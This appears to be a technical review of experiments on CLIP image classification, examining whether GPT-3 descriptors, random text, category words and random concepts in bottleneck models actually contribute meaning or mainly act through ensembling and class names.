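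Separate random lists are also a fairer comparison for GPT-3's descriptors than shared nonsense, because they too differ between classes. GPT-3's lists beat the random ones by 1.7 points with ViT-B/32, or 1.1 without EuroSAT, and by about 1.5 with the other two encoders, so matching descriptors to the right class raises accuracy. GPT-3's lists may nearly tie with shared random text because the gain from relevant content is offset by a loss from descriptor parts that do not cancel between classes.

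Results from scrambled lists also suggest that, for these descriptors, using the same text for every class helped more than having the right words in the wrong order. The scrambled lists still contained the right words for each class, but they did worse than one random list shared by all classes.

### Noise added directly to the embeddings

Roth and colleagues tested whether averaging over random noise in the class vectors would also help, and it did not. They made 30 noisy copies of each plain class vector, drawn from a von Mises-Fisher distribution, the counterpart of a bell curve for directions. Its concentration parameter $\kappa$ sets how tightly the copies cluster. At very high $\kappa$, accuracy was the same as plain CLIP's. Adding more noise only lowered accuracy, which fell sharply once $\kappa$ dropped to about 10,000.

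The derivation explains the difference. The plain prompt is itself a class name with some surrounding text, so its vector $u_{c,0}$ contains an interaction $r_{c,0}$, just as the random prompts do. Write each noisy copy as $u_{c,0}+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages to zero. The mean of the copies is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(u_{c,0}+\varepsilon_i\big)=u_{c,0}+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i,$$

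which approaches $u_{c,0}$ as $n$ grows. The plain prompt's interaction is present in every copy and never averages out. The best possible outcome is plain CLIP's own accuracy, and with only 30 copies some noise remains. (Keeping the noisy vectors at length 1 shortens their mean slightly, but by the same factor for every class.)

CLIP's encoder processes random text together with the class name, so each new text replaces the old interaction between the two with another one. The average therefore moves away from the plain prompt's vector and towards the part contributed by the class name. Randomness helps only when it replaces the error already in the plain prompt's vector.

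### Hand-written prompts

Random text works much like the template ensembles that Radford and colleagues introduced with CLIP. Those ensembles use the same templates for all classes, so the template's own contribution cancels too. *Clipstral* (2026), which introduces a model for images, video and text, describes averaging over several templates as standard and uses the original 80 for ImageNet. In *Cluster-Aware Prompt Ensemble Learning for Few-Shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation* (2025), these 80 templates raise the ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 66.92% to 68.57%.

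Roth and colleagues compared WaffleCLIP, which adds random text to the prompt, with 30 templates drawn at random from a set of 80 hand-written ones. Across eleven datasets, ViT-B/32 averaged 55.01% accuracy with the plain prompt, 55.58% with the templates and 56.31% with random text. Random text beat the templates on eight of the datasets. Without EuroSAT, the average gain over the plain prompt falls to 0.1 points for the templates and 1.1 points for random text.

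The comparison is somewhat unfair to the templates. Radford and colleagues wrote the 80 templates for ImageNet, and some, such as "a tattoo of a {class}", make little sense for textures or satellite images. *Clipstral* follows the usual practice of choosing separate templates for each of the other datasets. Liao and colleagues also found a smaller difference between templates and random text when they used all 80 templates with ViT-B/16. On nine datasets other than ImageNet and EuroSAT, the plain prompt averaged 67.1%, the templates 67.6%, GPT-3's descriptors 67.5% and WaffleCLIP 67.7%. On four altered versions of ImageNet, the templates scored slightly higher than WaffleCLIP, 59.4% to 59.1%. Random text takes less effort than hand-written templates, but there is little reason to think it is better than well-chosen ones.

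An ensemble can benefit even from templates that perform poorly on their own. With SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, the origami template alone scored 79.94%, and the best single template scored 84.53%. Averaging all seven templates raised accuracy to 85.03%, and *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* reports that poor templates such as the origami one contributed to that gain.

### Mean against maximum

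With GPT-3's descriptors on eleven datasets, Roth and colleagues got 56.05% accuracy by averaging over each class's descriptors. They also tried scoring each class by its best-matching descriptor alone, which could be enough if CLIP used descriptors the way a person recognises a waffle by its grid pattern. This gave 54.74%, slightly below plain CLIP's 55.01%. Without EuroSAT, the best match and plain CLIP were level at about 56.5%, still behind the average at 57.3%. The best match beat the average only on Oxford Pets, by 1.5 points.

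Roth and colleagues concluded that CLIP cannot use the additional meaning, but the derivation suggests a weaker conclusion. Taking the maximum selects the prompt with the most favourable error. The largest of several random errors tends to grow with their number, while their average shrinks, so taking the maximum should reduce accuracy whether or not the descriptors are meaningful. SigLIP 2 shows the same pattern with generic templates, which describe no class features. Choosing the class of the single nearest prompt gave 83.87% accuracy, more than a percentage point lower than averaging the prompts.

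Ma and colleagues repeated the test with descriptions that they had selected using labelled images, five per class. The mean and the maximum differed by at most 1.4 points on each of nine datasets, and the maximum was better on five. On Flowers102, for example, the maximum reached 68.29%, compared with 66.99% for the mean. Averaging seems to matter much less when each description fits its class. This may be partly because their method compares only the three most likely classes for each image, so there are fewer chances for a large error to change the prediction.

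*AutoCLIP* (Metzen, Saranrittichai and Mummadi, 2023) uses a method between taking the mean over prompts and taking the maximum. For each image, it gives more weight to the added texts whose prompts are most similar to the image, but keeps the weights fairly even and the same for every class. With 100 of WaffleCLIP's random texts, this beat equal weights in 38 of 42 combinations of model and dataset, usually by about a point or less. Because the classes share the same weights, the descriptor parts still cancel when classes are compared, so some random texts evidently combine better than others with the class names that are plausible for a given image.

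### When the interaction is useful

The interaction, treated so far as an error to remove, can also carry meaning. Roth and colleagues asked GPT-3 for one broad category per dataset and put it before every class name, as in "A photo of a food: a waffle." For three of the eight datasets, the answer was too general to use. Adding the category raised plain CLIP's average from 57.34% to 58.96%. Because the category word is the same for all classes, it can help only through the interaction, for instance by making "boxer" more likely to mean a dog than an athlete.

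The wrong category word can lower accuracy. On Oxford Pets, "breed" raised accuracy from 85.06% to 86.73%, but "place" lowered it to 79.91%. On CUB, however, "food" and "land use" worked slightly better than "bird", so a gain from a category word doesn't prove that CLIP used its meaning.

Some nonsense also helps far more consistently than chance would suggest. Liao and colleagues used 16 labelled images per ImageNet class to search for useful chains of words from a list of 10,000 common ones. One chain, "tue alot itself", reached 69.0% on ImageNet alone, compared with 68.4% for all 80 hand-written templates together. Averaging cannot explain that result, because there is only one prompt per class. The phrase must interact with the model in a way that favours the right classes, and the labelled images made it possible to find.

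### Adding real descriptors to random text

GPT-3's descriptors change more of plain CLIP's predictions than random text does, but their meaning may not be the reason. The random text is the same for every class, while GPT-3's lists differ between classes. With any class-specific list, parts of the descriptors don't cancel when CLIP compares classes, and these parts can change predictions whether the descriptors are right or wrong.

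A more direct test is to add the descriptors to random text. The best average that Roth and colleagues report with ViT-B/32, 60.21%, combines random text, GPT-3's descriptors and category words. The right baseline is random text with category words, because WaffleCLIP's 58.57% was obtained without category words. Roth and colleagues give 59.47% for this baseline, but the individual results behind that figure average 59.68%, so the gain from the descriptors is closer to 0.5 points than to 0.7. The gain is also about 0.5 points with ViT-L/14 and ResNet-50. With ViT-B/32, most of it comes from EuroSAT, and the other seven datasets together gain less than 0.2 points.

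On flowers, aircraft and cars, adding descriptors did not improve the average, which went from 51.78% to 51.67%. The clearest positive result came from the mix of descriptors and random text without category words, which beat random text alone by 0.6 points with ViT-L/14. The largest gains were 2.4 points on DTD and 1.4 on Oxford Pets, the two datasets where GPT-3's descriptors alone had beaten random text by the most.

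### Larger models

The benefit of random text may be smaller in other models. Liao and colleagues tested three larger models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP. On ten datasets, WaffleCLIP improved on the plain prompt by 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1 points with these models, compared with 0.8 points with OpenAI's ViT-B/32. On four altered versions of ImageNet, it was slightly worse than the plain prompt with all three models, but 1.4 points better with ViT-B/32.

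The plain prompts of these models may contain less error to remove, or nonsense may disturb their text encoders more. Size alone is unlikely to be the reason, because OpenAI's ViT-L/14 gained 1.6 points from random text in Roth and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used different datasets, however, and the OpenCLIP models also had different training data.

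## What descriptions contribute once the class name is removed

Every prompt in classification by description includes the class name, and averaging over several prompts raises accuracy by itself, so the method's accuracy does not show how much the descriptions contribute. Replacing the descriptions with nonsense while keeping the name can show only whether descriptions add much to a name that CLIP already knows. Testing what descriptions can do alone requires removing the name.

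### Bird descriptions without bird names

Pham, Chen and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *PEEB* on the 200 bird species of CUB. They deleted the species names from Menon and Vondrick's prompts and, separately, swapped each descriptor for one from another species. They also tested PEEB, their own classifier, which uses descriptions but no names. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Random guessing would score 0.5%, and plain CLIP scored 52.02%.

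| Classifier | Original descriptors | Swapped descriptors |
|---|---|---|
| Menon and Vondrick's, with names | 53.78 | 52.88 |
| Menon and Vondrick's, without names | 5.89 | 0.59 |
| PEEB, without names | 64.33 | 0.88 |

With the names present, accuracy was only 0.9 points higher with the right descriptors than with the wrong ones. Without the names, the gap was 5.3 points, so the names do hide some of what the descriptors contribute. But with the right descriptors alone, the classifier identified only one bird in 17, which is too few to be of much use. Nearly all of the original accuracy came from the names.

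Pham and colleagues also replaced the common names with scientific ones, so that "Painted Bunting" became "Passerina ciris". Such names were rare in CLIP's training data, and its accuracy fell to 5.95%. The accuracy of Menon and Vondrick's classifier fell to 7.66%, and on NABirds, a set of 555 bird classes, it fell from 41.01% to 6.27%. The descriptors did not make up for the unfamiliar names, although a description should be most useful when the name is unfamiliar.

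PEEB depends on its descriptions far more. It locates twelve parts of the bird, such as the beak and the wings, compares each part with a text that GPT-4 wrote about that part of each species, and adds up the twelve results. Swapping the texts between species reduced its accuracy almost to chance. However, Pham and colleagues had trained PEEB on nearly 295,000 images paired with these texts, including other photographs of the CUB species. This training could link a species to any fixed text, true or false, and swapping would then break the link. When they checked 20 species, they found that on average 45% of GPT-4's descriptions did not fit the bird.

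The results for species left out of training are better evidence that PEEB uses the meaning of the descriptions. PEEB correctly identified 41.74% of images of these species on one standard split of CUB, and 20.31% on a harder split where they are less closely related to the training species. A model can evidently learn to recognise birds from descriptions, though CLIP can do so only slightly without such training.

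### Keeping the name in a single prompt

Ma and colleagues use a less drastic test that also works on other subjects. Each class has one prompt with its name and several texts without it. For apple pie, these could be "An image of apple pie.", "crispy brown crust" and "graham cracker crust". Random text can no longer produce new variants of the class name, so any gain has to come from the texts themselves. Since the name is probably the most informative text, it has its own weight $w$:

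$$s_w(c,x)=w\,\cos\big(E_I(x),E_T(p_c)\big)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(E_I(x),E_T(d_{c,j})\big).$$

Here $p_c$ is the prompt with the name of class $c$, and $d_{c,1},\dots,d_{c,m}$ are the descriptions of that class. (The published formula also divides by the number of texts, which doesn't change any predictions if every class has the same number.) The classifier is plain CLIP when $w$ is very large and uses only the descriptions when $w=0$.

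A language model normally writes each description for a particular class. Ma and colleagues suspected that many of these descriptions do not separate similar classes. Parrots and sparrows both have feathers, for instance. They therefore reassign the descriptions using labelled images:

1. Collect all the descriptions for a dataset in one pool and discard the information about which class each was written for.
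2. Take $n$ labelled images of each class and record CLIP's average similarity between that class and every description in the pool.
3. For a new image, let plain CLIP pick the $k$ most likely classes from their names. In the main experiments, $k$ is 3.
4. For each class on this shortlist, subtract the other classes' average similarities from its own, description by description. Keep the five descriptions with the largest positive differences.
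5. Score the shortlisted classes with the formula above and predict the best one.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose albatross and penguin are both on the shortlist. If "is a seabird" has an average similarity of 0.26 to both, it doesn't help tell them apart. If "sailing through the air" has an average similarity of 0.25 for albatrosses and 0.19 for penguins, the difference of 0.06 makes it a good choice for the albatross. A class can therefore have different descriptions for different images, depending on which other classes are on the shortlist.

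The procedure trains no weights, but it uses many labeled images. Ma and colleagues used 732 per class for ImageNet, or 732,000 in total, and 29 per class for CUB. Fewer may be enough, since in a test on CUB with the class name in every prompt, accuracy was 54.00% with five images per class and 55.59% with 25.

### Accuracy from descriptions alone

The next table shows the results at $w=0$ with ViT-B/32. Llama 3, an open language model from Meta, wrote the descriptions to tell similar classes apart. For the random assignment, Ma and colleagues gave these descriptions to classes at random. The second column is the accuracy of guessing among all classes.

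| Dataset | Guessing | Random assignment | As the language model assigned them | Chosen with labelled images | Plain CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.08 | 11.65 | 50.16 | 61.87 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 10.69 | 43.98 | 54.74 |
| CUB | 0.50 | 0.43 | 3.47 | 41.53 | 51.69 |
| EuroSAT | 10.00 | 11.61 | 28.11 | 43.24 | 40.92 |
| Places365 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 21.36 | 36.36 | 39.01 |
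| DTD | 2.13 | 2.45 | 17.77 | 43.09 | 43.09 |
| Flowers102 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 3.19 | 51.52 | 62.81 |

Without the class name, randomly assigned descriptions do no better than guessing. Descriptions matched to the class the language model wrote them for do better on every dataset. They reach more than a third of plain CLIP's accuracy on scenes, textures and satellite images, but only a small fraction of it on birds and flowers. One likely reason is that scene descriptions often name things that define the scene, such as ski lifts, whereas many bird species share features such as a white belly.

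The chosen descriptions seem to do far better than either, but the comparison is unfair because they are scored only on a shortlist of three classes, which CLIP picked using the class names. Setting $w$ to zero removes the name from the final score but not from the shortlisting.

The scores in the other two columns were almost certainly obtained without the shortlist. The shortlist always includes plain CLIP's first choice, so on ImageNet it contains the right class for at least 61.87% of images. Picking one of its three classes at random would be right for at least a third of that, or 20.6% of images. Random assignment scored 0.08%, which fits a choice among all 1,000 classes. The language model's assignments scored 11.65%, also below 20.6%. On CUB, both scores are again below the minimum for a random pick from the shortlist, which is 17.2%.

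Ma and colleagues checked whether the shortlist alone explains their gains. When they restricted the language model's original assignments to the three classes, accuracy changed by at most about a tenth of a point. But they used the best value of $w$ for each dataset, with the name still in the score. Plain CLIP's first choice is always on the shortlist, so the restriction has little effect when the name dominates the score, though it could have a large effect at $w=0$.

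Still, the chosen descriptions do separate the three shortlisted classes. A random pick from the shortlist would be right at most 33.3% of the time, and the descriptions exceed this on all seven datasets. But they usually don't improve on the class name. Keeping CLIP's first choice would have been more accurate on five of the seven datasets, equally accurate on DTD, and less accurate only on EuroSAT.

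### Choosing from random characters

The chosen descriptions might separate the classes because of their meaning, or because labelled images were used to choose them. The selection rule itself takes no account of meaning. Let $\mu_a$ be the average image vector of class $a$ in the labelled set. The average similarity between the class and a text $t$ is then $\mu_a\cdot E_T(t)$, and the difference between class $a$ and a rival $a'$ is

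$$(\mu_a-\mu_{a'})\cdot E_T(t).$$

The rule ranks texts higher when their vectors point from the rival's average image towards the average image of class $a$. In a large pool of random strings, some will have vectors that point this way by chance.

Ma and colleagues tried a pool of random characters, which they labeled "Random Characters" in the first version of their paper and only "Random" in the version published at AAAI in 2025. The table compares the pools with the class name in one prompt and $w$ at its best value for each entry. The other descriptions are Menon and Vondrick's GPT-3 lists, with GPT-3.5 lists for Flowers102.

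| Dataset | Plain CLIP | Real descriptions, random assignment | Real descriptions, original assignment | Random characters, chosen | Real descriptions, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 61.87 | 61.88 | 61.99 | 62.18 | 62.57 |
| ImageNetV2 | 54.74 | 54.86 | 55.09 | 55.22 | 55.48 |
| CUB | 51.69 | 52.00 | 51.79 | 52.31 | 53.80 |
| EuroSAT | 40.92 | 41.46 | 43.31 | 40.82 | 49.89 |
| Places365 | 39.01 | 38.98 | 39.91 | 40.44 | 42.64 |
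| DTD | 43.09 | 43.24 | 43.09 | 44.73 | 47.23 |
| Flowers102 | 62.81 | 62.81 | 62.97 | 66.12 | 66.37 |

Random characters chosen with labelled images beat the original descriptions on six of the seven datasets. On Flowers102, they gained 3.3 points over plain CLIP, nearly as much as real descriptions chosen in the same way. Excluding EuroSAT, the average gain over plain CLIP was 1.3 points for the chosen characters and 2.5 points for the chosen descriptions. So using labelled images to choose from a pool of meaningless text is enough to get about half of the improvement.

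Ma and colleagues conclude that meaning helps if the descriptions are well chosen. The best evidence for this is their comparison of real descriptions with random characters, in which both pools went through the same selection. Real descriptions did better on every dataset, by about a quarter of a point on Flowers102 and ImageNetV2, 1.5 points on CUB, and at least 2.2 on Places365 and DTD. However, random characters may be a weak control. If their text vectors differ from one another less than those of real phrases, the selection has less variety to choose from. A pool of ordinary words from an unrelated subject would be a stricter control.

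The nine-point lead on EuroSAT is less reliable. The dataset came without a training split, so Ma and colleagues set the number of selection images at 1,000 per class, and some of these images may also have been in the test set. The lead disappeared with the larger encoder ViT-L/14 and descriptions written to tell classes apart, where chosen descriptions reached 55.68% and randomly assigned ones reached 56.39%. With the same encoder, chosen descriptions still beat randomly assigned ones by 3.2 points on CUB and 5.6 points on Flowers102.

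Without selection, the descriptions added almost nothing. Leaving out EuroSAT, they gained an average of 0.3 points over plain CLIP in their original assignment and 0.1 points in a random one. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the best $w$ was picked afterwards and a large $w$ always reproduces plain CLIP. But the small gains are not proof that ensembling caused the gains in earlier studies. On the same six datasets, Ma and colleagues measured a gain of only 0.1 points when the class name was in every prompt, much less than Roth and colleagues had found.

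ALIGN, a model from Google similar to CLIP, gave much the same result. On DTD, a texture dataset, descriptions raised its accuracy from 55.00% to 57.29% when assigned to their original classes and to 57.18% when assigned at random. Using labelled images to choose the descriptions raised it to 59.79%.

### Whether the chosen descriptions are true

If the gains came from meaning, the chosen descriptions should also fit their classes. Many of the examples that Ma and colleagues list do fit. A highway gets "road markings" and "vehicles", a ski slope gets "icy slopes" and "ski lifts", and the Great Pyrenees, a large white dog, gets "a white, fluffy coat".

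Other descriptions are wrong or irrelevant. The Bengal, a short-haired cat, gets "thick, fluffy coat" and "bushy eyebrows and beard". A ballroom gets "skaters wearing figure skates", and a stained surface gets "stretchy and flexible". These phrases met the rule's only requirement, which is a higher average similarity to the labelled images of their class than to those of competing classes. Someone who read them as the reasons for a prediction would sometimes learn something false about the class.

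The selection shows that CLIP's similarity to a phrase can be informative even when the phrase is false. The figure skaters may match ballrooms because both involve people moving on a wide, polished floor, but that is a guess. If a description is meant to explain a classification, it matters whether it was chosen because it is true or because it happened to separate the classes.

### Comparing whole lists without accuracy

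Accuracy is a poor measure of a descriptor list while the names remain in it. Lin and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that needs neither names nor class labels. They delete the class names, merge the descriptors of all classes into one list, and represent each image by its CLIP similarities to everything on the list. Then they find the image's $k$ nearest neighbours in this representation and in that of DINOv2, an image model trained without text. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two have in common:

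$$\text{alignment}=\frac{|N_{\text{descriptors}}\cap N_{\text{DINOv2}}|}{k},$$

where $N$ stands for the set of neighbours and $k$ is about the number of images per class. A high score means that the descriptors group images much as a purely visual model does.

When Lin and colleagues removed the class names from the descriptor prompts, the methods ranked in the same order on CUB, NABirds and CIFAR-100. A fixed set of randomly drawn descriptors scored lowest, followed by WaffleCLIP's random text and then Menon and Vondrick's descriptors. ESCHER, which rewrites its descriptors over many rounds, matched or beat Menon and Vondrick's method, and the class names alone scored highest. When the names stayed in all the prompts, there was no consistent pattern. Lin and colleagues think this may be because even the carefully written lists depend more on the names than on their own content.

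The ranking agrees with the other experiments, but it may partly reflect how many different texts each list contains. Once the class names are removed, a few random endings shared by all classes leave only a few numbers to describe each image, whereas separate lists for 200 species leave many more. Lin and colleagues consider the score most informative for lists of fewer than 100 descriptors and warn that it is sensitive to uneven class sizes.

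They also measured how well descriptors match the kind of captions such models learn from. For each descriptor, they searched five million image-caption pairs for similar captions and averaged the similarity between those captions and their images. Both random sets scored lower than real descriptors. Descriptors with fewer similar captions tended to score higher, perhaps because a rare, specific phrase corresponds to a more consistent picture than a common word such as "animal". Unlike accuracy, both measures can distinguish real descriptors from nonsense, but neither shows whether a descriptor is true of its class.

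### Broad category words

Prompts with a category word such as "food" instead keep the class name and are meant to clarify which of its meanings applies.

In experiments by Roth and colleagues, category words raised plain CLIP's average accuracy from 57.34% to 58.96%, slightly more than GPT-3's detailed descriptors did. But the EuroSAT dataset accounts for over 60% of that gain. Without it, category words raise the average from 59.7% to 60.4%, and the descriptors raise it slightly more, to 60.7%.

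Roth and colleagues also tried every category word on each of the five datasets that had one, which shows how much the right word matters. GPT-3's own word for each dataset is on the diagonal, from "bird" for CUB to "breed" for Oxford Pets:

| Dataset | No category | "bird" | "land use" | "place" | "food" | "breed" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 51.28 | 52.23 | 52.62 | 51.47 | 52.47 | 51.50 |
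| EuroSAT | 40.78 | 41.89 | 48.86 | 40.61 | 47.81 | 44.19 |
| Places365 | 39.12 | 37.65 | 38.71 | 39.31 | 38.12 | 37.28 |
| Food101 | 82.59 | 79.86 | 81.98 | 83.35 | 84.66 | 79.41 |
| Oxford Pets | 85.06 | 83.65 | 82.42 | 79.91 | 83.54 | 86.73 |

The intended word was the best on four of the five datasets, where chance would make it the best on one. The evidence is strongest for dishes and pets. Across those two datasets, seven of the eight wrong words lowered accuracy, by up to five points, and only the right word clearly raised it. These datasets also contain many ambiguous names, such as "boxer", which the right category word can clarify.

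On bird photographs, "land use" beat "bird" by only 0.4 points, or about 23 test images, which is too small a difference to need a special explanation. All five words helped slightly on these photographs, even though a name like "Laysan albatross" needs little clarification.

The EuroSAT results are harder to reconcile with the idea that category words work through their meaning. "Land use" raised accuracy by 8.1 points, the largest gain from a category word, but "food", which is unrelated to the dataset's satellite images, raised it by 7.0.

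Suitable category words also helped when Roth and colleagues combined them with WaffleCLIP's random text on three further datasets. "Flower" added 0.9 points on Flowers102, "aircraft" added 2.8 on the aircraft images and "car" added 0.8 on Stanford Cars. With the larger ViT-L/14, however, category words raised WaffleCLIP's average over the original eight datasets by less than 0.2 points. Roth and colleagues suggest that the larger model already associates each name with its most common meaning, so a category word would clarify little.

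## Random words as concepts in a trained bottleneck

WaffleCLIP always puts its random text next to a class name. In a concept bottleneck, a random phrase such as "boy champagne" appears without a class name, and its score can affect the prediction only through the final layer, which learns from labelled images. The bottleneck does not average over prompts, so the ensembling that helps WaffleCLIP cannot explain why random concepts work here.

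Most of such a classifier's accuracy comes from training on labelled images, even when the concepts make sense. On Stanford Cars, Yan and colleagues measured 5.42% accuracy using GPT-3's attributes without class names or training. After they trained a linear layer on the scores, accuracy was 75.13% with the attributes and 75.09% with random phrases.

### Random phrases against GPT-3's attributes

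Each random concept in this experiment consists of one to five English words, such as "allied whose acrobat" or "eight centered lobby heads". GPT-3's attributes for birds, by contrast, include "sloping forehead" and "distinctive white throat". Yan and colleagues used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, whose image vector has 512 numbers, and trained one linear layer on CLIP's similarity scores between images and phrases.

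The table gives accuracy in per cent for 4 and for 512 concepts. For flowers, food and pets, the larger set is GPT-3's whole list for the dataset, and it is compared with an equal number of random phrases. The last column gives linear probe accuracy for the four datasets where Yan and colleagues report it.

| Dataset | Random, 4 | GPT-3, 4 | Random, 512 | GPT-3, 512 | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
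| CUB | 2.42 | 12.98 | 64.79 | 67.64 | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 31.26 | 60.30 | 92.81 | 93.67 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.17 | 16.13 | 77.40 | 77.55 | 79.30 |
| Flowers102 | 3.33 | 28.92 | 90.20 | 90.78 | 92.35 |
| Food101 | 7.79 | 16.23 | 82.65 | 82.50 | – |
| Oxford Pets | 14.31 | 28.07 | 83.61 | 86.01 | – |
| Stanford Cars | 5.06 | 13.41 | 75.09 | 75.13 | 79.95 |
| ImageNet animals (397 classes) | 3.78 | 8.81 | 75.12 | 75.75 | 75.31 |

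With the larger sets, random phrases come within one point of GPT-3's attributes on six of the eight datasets, and the average gap is 0.9 points. The largest gap is on CUB, at 2.85 points, or about 165 of the 5,794 test images, although Yan and colleagues describe the two as equally good on CUB at 512 concepts. GPT-3's list may have had a small unfair advantage there because it was not completely free of class names. One of its attributes begins "male mallards have a green head", and the mallard is one of the 200 species.

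On three of the four datasets with linear-probe results, a classifier that uses concept scores instead of the image vector loses about as much accuracy with GPT-3's attributes as with random phrases. On Stanford Cars, for example, both score almost five points below the linear probe. On the ImageNet animals, both are within half a point of it, with GPT-3's attributes slightly above and random phrases slightly below.

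However, random phrases need to be numerous. On CUB, Yan and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy when they cut the number of phrases from 512 to 256, although their introduction claims only that a quarter can be removed. At 64 phrases, accuracy had dropped dramatically. With only four concepts, GPT-3's attributes beat random phrases on every dataset.

The comparison at small sizes probably exaggerates the value of meaning, because GPT-3's attributes were also selected for how well they separate the classes. Yan and colleagues use the labelled images to search GPT-3's list for such attributes. This selection matters a great deal when there are few attributes. On CUB, eight attributes selected this way gave 31.67% accuracy, while eight drawn evenly from the list gave 7.02%. The four attributes in the table were evidently selected this way too, since they reached 12.98%, more than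 the eight drawn evenly. The random phrases seem not to have been selected this way.

In another test, Yan and colleagues kept the search but asked GPT-3 for "useless" visual features of each bird instead of useful ones. Accuracy with eight concepts fell from 31.67% to 19.64%. The content of the list therefore matters when there are few concepts, though less than the search does.

### Colour words joined to "wings"

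Yan and colleagues built a third set from phrases that are relevant to birds but nearly all alike. Each phrase combines one to three random colours with the word "wings", as in "orange wings" or "lime,navy wings". On CUB, this set did worse than random words when there were many concepts and better when there were few.

They attribute the first result to similar phrases having similar text vectors. A photograph that scores high on "orange wings" tends to score high on "red wings" too, so each additional phrase adds little information. Random phrases' vectors point in more varied directions, so each score captures something different about the image. With hundreds of concepts, this variety helped more than relevance to birds did.

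With few concepts, the order reverses, and the "wings" phrases do better than random words. The "wings" phrases are still too similar to one another, which can only be a disadvantage, so their lead is probably due to their meaning. A few scores for wing colour give much more useful information about a bird than a few scores for phrases like "boy champagne".

### How many random concepts are enough

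In *Concept Flow Models*, Wang and Paschke (2026) repeated the random-word test with the same version of CLIP. They drew their concepts from 30,000 phrases, each made of one to five words from a list of about 500,000 English words. They compared these with the same number of concepts from LaBo, the bottleneck that uses GPT-3 phrases. All figures are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Random words | LaBo | Linear probe |
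|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 60 | 89.20 | 90.93 | 94.59 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 200 | 68.50 | 70.98 | 77.53 |
| UCF-101 (frames from videos) | 101 | 202 | 79.15 | 84.62 | 95.00 |
| CUB | 200 | 400 | 52.23 | 65.13 | 71.68 |
| TinyImageNet (small images) | 200 | 400 | 68.78 | 69.86 | 75.25 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 1,000 | 72.82 | 72.86 | 73.03 |

Random words, LaBo and the linear probe score within about 0.2 points of one another on ImageNet, where the concepts outnumber the 512 entries of the image vector. That gap is smaller than the variation between runs. On the other datasets, which have fewer than 512 concepts, LaBo is ahead by one to thirteen points.

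The gap on CUB is far larger than the one Yan and colleagues found. They measured 64.79% with 512 random phrases, while Wang and Paschke measured 52.23% with 400. The smaller number of phrases may explain part of this, but the training also differed. Wang and Paschke held back a fifth of the training images and trained for at most 200 passes through the data, while Yan and colleagues allowed up to 5,000. These settings did not hurt LaBo, which reached 65.13%, compared with the 62.61% that Yan and colleagues report for it with 400 concepts. Random phrases may produce scores that differ only slightly between birds, so that the final layer needs longer training to use them, but neither study tested this.

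Since each dataset in the table has its own number of concepts, the table alone cannot separate the effect of the number from that of the images. Wang and Paschke therefore also varied the number of random phrases on one dataset, CIFAR-10:

| Random concepts | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 63.46 | 72.02 | 84.01 | 89.78 | 91.26 | 92.25 | 92.63 |

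Here 64 random phrases already come within three points of 512, whereas on CUB they did far worse than the larger sets. Distinguishing ten broad classes, such as ships and frogs, evidently takes fewer scores than distinguishing 200 bird species. The same number of concepts can therefore be a stricter test on one dataset than on another.

### Random letters and Roman law

Dictionary words have meanings, so some could fit the images by chance. Tapli and colleagues ruled this out with 2,500 strings of 5 to 14 lowercase letters, such as "gsankm", "qkfns" and "foqmegkdcp". They took the words for the Roman law list from the Wikipedia article and removed near-synonyms. The list contains technical terms such as "mancipatio", a Roman procedure for transferring property, but also "magistrate", "military", "enjoy" and "obvious".

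The classifier follows the design of the Label-free model, with two linear layers on ResNet-50 features. The first layer learns to reproduce concept scores from SAIL, a vision-language model that compares images with text as CLIP does.

On ImageNet100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, both lists gave more than 85% accuracy, compared with 91.30% for the linear probe. In a separate comparison, the same linear bottleneck reached 87.96%, apparently with GPT-3's concepts, so replacing real concepts with nonsense lowered accuracy by at most about three points. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the choice between GPT-3's concepts and random strings also made little difference. The choice made a large difference only when Tapli and colleagues added a non-linear step to the concept layer.

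The next table compares the two main experiments. Yan and colleagues do not report a linear probe for CUB, so the table uses the one Wang and Paschke measured with the same encoder. The Roman law list must have at least 250 terms, because Tapli and colleagues used its 250 highest-scoring terms in another measurement.

| | Yan and colleagues | Tapli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CUB, 200 bird species | ImageNet100, 100 classes |
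| Image features | CLIP ViT-B/32, 512 numbers | ResNet-50, 2,048 numbers |
| Nonsense concepts | 4 to 512 random phrases | 2,500 letter strings, or at least 250 Roman law terms |
| Concept layer | Computed directly from the text | Learned, to imitate SAIL's scores |
| Accuracy with nonsense | 64.79% with 512 phrases | Over 85% with either list |
| Linear probe | 71.68% | 91.30% |

In the first experiment, the concept scores are CLIP's own similarities, passed unadjusted to the final layer. The high accuracy therefore shows that these similarities contain a great deal of information about the species even when the phrases have nothing to do with birds. Yan and colleagues also varied the number of phrases and found that the effect weakens when there are few. Real attributes do better in that case, but the experiment is less informative about why, because the real attributes were also better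 selected.

The second experiment shows that the effect does not require CLIP's image encoder or real words. However, its concept layer is itself trained, and high accuracy doesn't measure how well that layer learned its task. The predicted score for "gsankm" could differ considerably from SAIL's score and still help the second layer recognise a class. The experiment also doesn't show whether the effect holds for small concept lists. The 2,500 strings outnumber the 2,048 image features, so nonsense should do especially well here.

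### Concept layers without any text

Neither experiment shows that the text contributes anything. Schmalwasser and colleagues used untrained random layers instead of text on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. As they added more random scores, accuracy approached that of the original network without a bottleneck.

They compared these layers with concept layers built in the usual ways. Some used concepts learned from Broden, a collection of images with labelled objects, parts and textures. Others used concepts from GPT-3 or from ConceptNet, a database of everyday knowledge. At equal size, the layers with meaningful concepts did only marginally better than the random ones.

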